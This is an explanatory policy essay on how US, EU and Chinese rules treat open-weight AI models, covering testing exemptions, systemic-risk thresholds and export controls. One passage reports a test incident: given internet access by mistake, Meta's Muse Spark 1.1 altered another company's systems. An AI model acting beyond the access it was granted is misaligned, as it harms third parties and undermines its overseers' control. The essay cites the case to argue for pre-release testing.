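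Some early evidence that the alarm was overdone is now out of date. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The strongest closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. GLM 5.3 came out in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since performed as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks.

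The lag therefore seems long enough for a well-staffed software company with early access to the best closed models. It is too short for organisations that take months to install updates, including many where a break-in does the most damage.

### Three approaches to regulation

Governments have taken quite different positions on open-weight models, and their rules depend on different kinds of oversight:

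| Rules | Treatment of open-weight models | Oversight they mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing framework, August 2026 | Reportedly exempt | Outside scrutiny by the government, with the provider in control afterwards |
| EU AI Act | Exempt from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Outside scrutiny by regulators, plus operator oversight of high-risk uses |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Exempt if already public, with simpler licensing for other open-source exports | Outside scrutiny by the government, before export |

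None of the frameworks relies on providers to supervise people who run downloaded copies of a model, because providers can't do so. The American framework comes closest to assuming that they can, since it concentrates on models that remain under their developers' control.

### The American exemption

The White House framework follows an executive order of 2 June 2026 and provides for voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The government had not yet published the framework when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, that it would cover the strongest products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models. The report describes a general exemption for open models, which *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should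 Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) takes to include Chinese ones.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, traces the exemption partly to an industry campaign led by the chip company Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in response to claims that Chinese developers had distilled American ones. The campaign argued that open models increase competition and that start-ups can adapt them cheaply. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips people need to run them.

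MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea. But he argues that the campaign won more than its case supported, because a good reason not to ban these models isn't a reason not to test them. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a tester's mistake gave version 1.1, a closed model, access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, publishing them would excuse version 1.2 from a review that version 1.1 would face, even though a fault in version 1.2 would be harder to correct.

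A government can test an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and use the result to decide whether publication is acceptable. This answers opponents of testing who say it would be pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards after the government has approved them. Because safeguards can be removed, testing before publication is more important. MacCarthy gives opponents a different answer, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This isn't very convincing, since a closed provider can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the account.

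The harder objection concerns enforcement. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He notes that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

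Both are partly right. A ban, like a developer's own withdrawal, would work much better on a model as large as Kimi K3 than on one that runs on a laptop. A rule that applies before publication is much stronger because no copies are circulating yet, but the US government can impose one directly only on American developers. For other developers, MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of access to the American market. He also thinks this would give the United States more to offer in its talks with China on AI safety.

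The exemption leaves the government testing open-weight models after their weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM 5.2 and 5.3. This is understandable for a Chinese model, whose developer may not want to hand it over early, but harder to defend for models from Amazon, Meta or Thinking Machines, because the government could ask those companies for early access.

The policy may not last. On 14 August, nine days after the exemption was reported, Axios wrote that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. MacCarthy wants Congress to make testing permanent and mandatory for both open and closed models. Any bill now before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

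### The European exemption and its limit

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts them from both requirements if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it restricts large sellers.

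The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer then has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues list these duties as evaluating the model, testing it against attack, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting it against theft and tampering. A company that significantly changes the capabilities or risk of someone else's model can take on the duties of a provider.

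A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that models are hard to monitor once their weights are public, and recommends that developers of such models put safeguards in place before release, document the models clearly and warn the people who build on them.

The EU's approach is more coherent than the American exemption because it considers what a model might do before deciding whether to regulate it more lightly for being open. Its weakness is that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5 well above that threshold but Kimi K2.5, a model of similar capability, well below it.

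Newer models raise the same problem. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

GLM 5.3 uses 40 billion weights per token, so by this rule it would cross the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens of training. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion, would need about 16 trillion. Moonshot doesn't disclose the amount of training data, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, and it may often have to do so for efficient open-weight models.

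The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. This could end access to a closed model throughout the EU, but already downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep working. The Act therefore depends heavily on what developers do before they publish, and on how operators supervise high-risk systems afterwards.

### Chinese export controls

China's general rules for AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with the dangers of very capable systems. Chinese standards officials have since asked developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and to tell people who download a model what risks and responsibilities come with it.

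On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

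The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights such as those of GLM 5.3. Simplified licensing could matter more, because if a Chinese developer needed even a quick approval before publishing its next model, officials could examine the model while they could still refuse it. But the draft is an export rule, and officials could also use this power to protect a Chinese company's commercial lead or put pressure on another country. A licence would show that Beijing was willing to let a model go abroad, but not that the model was safe.

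Since Chinese companies build most of the leading open-weight models, the Chinese government is better placed than the US government or the EU to block the release of a dangerous one. French and American hospitals that run Kimi or GLM have no say in how China would use that power.
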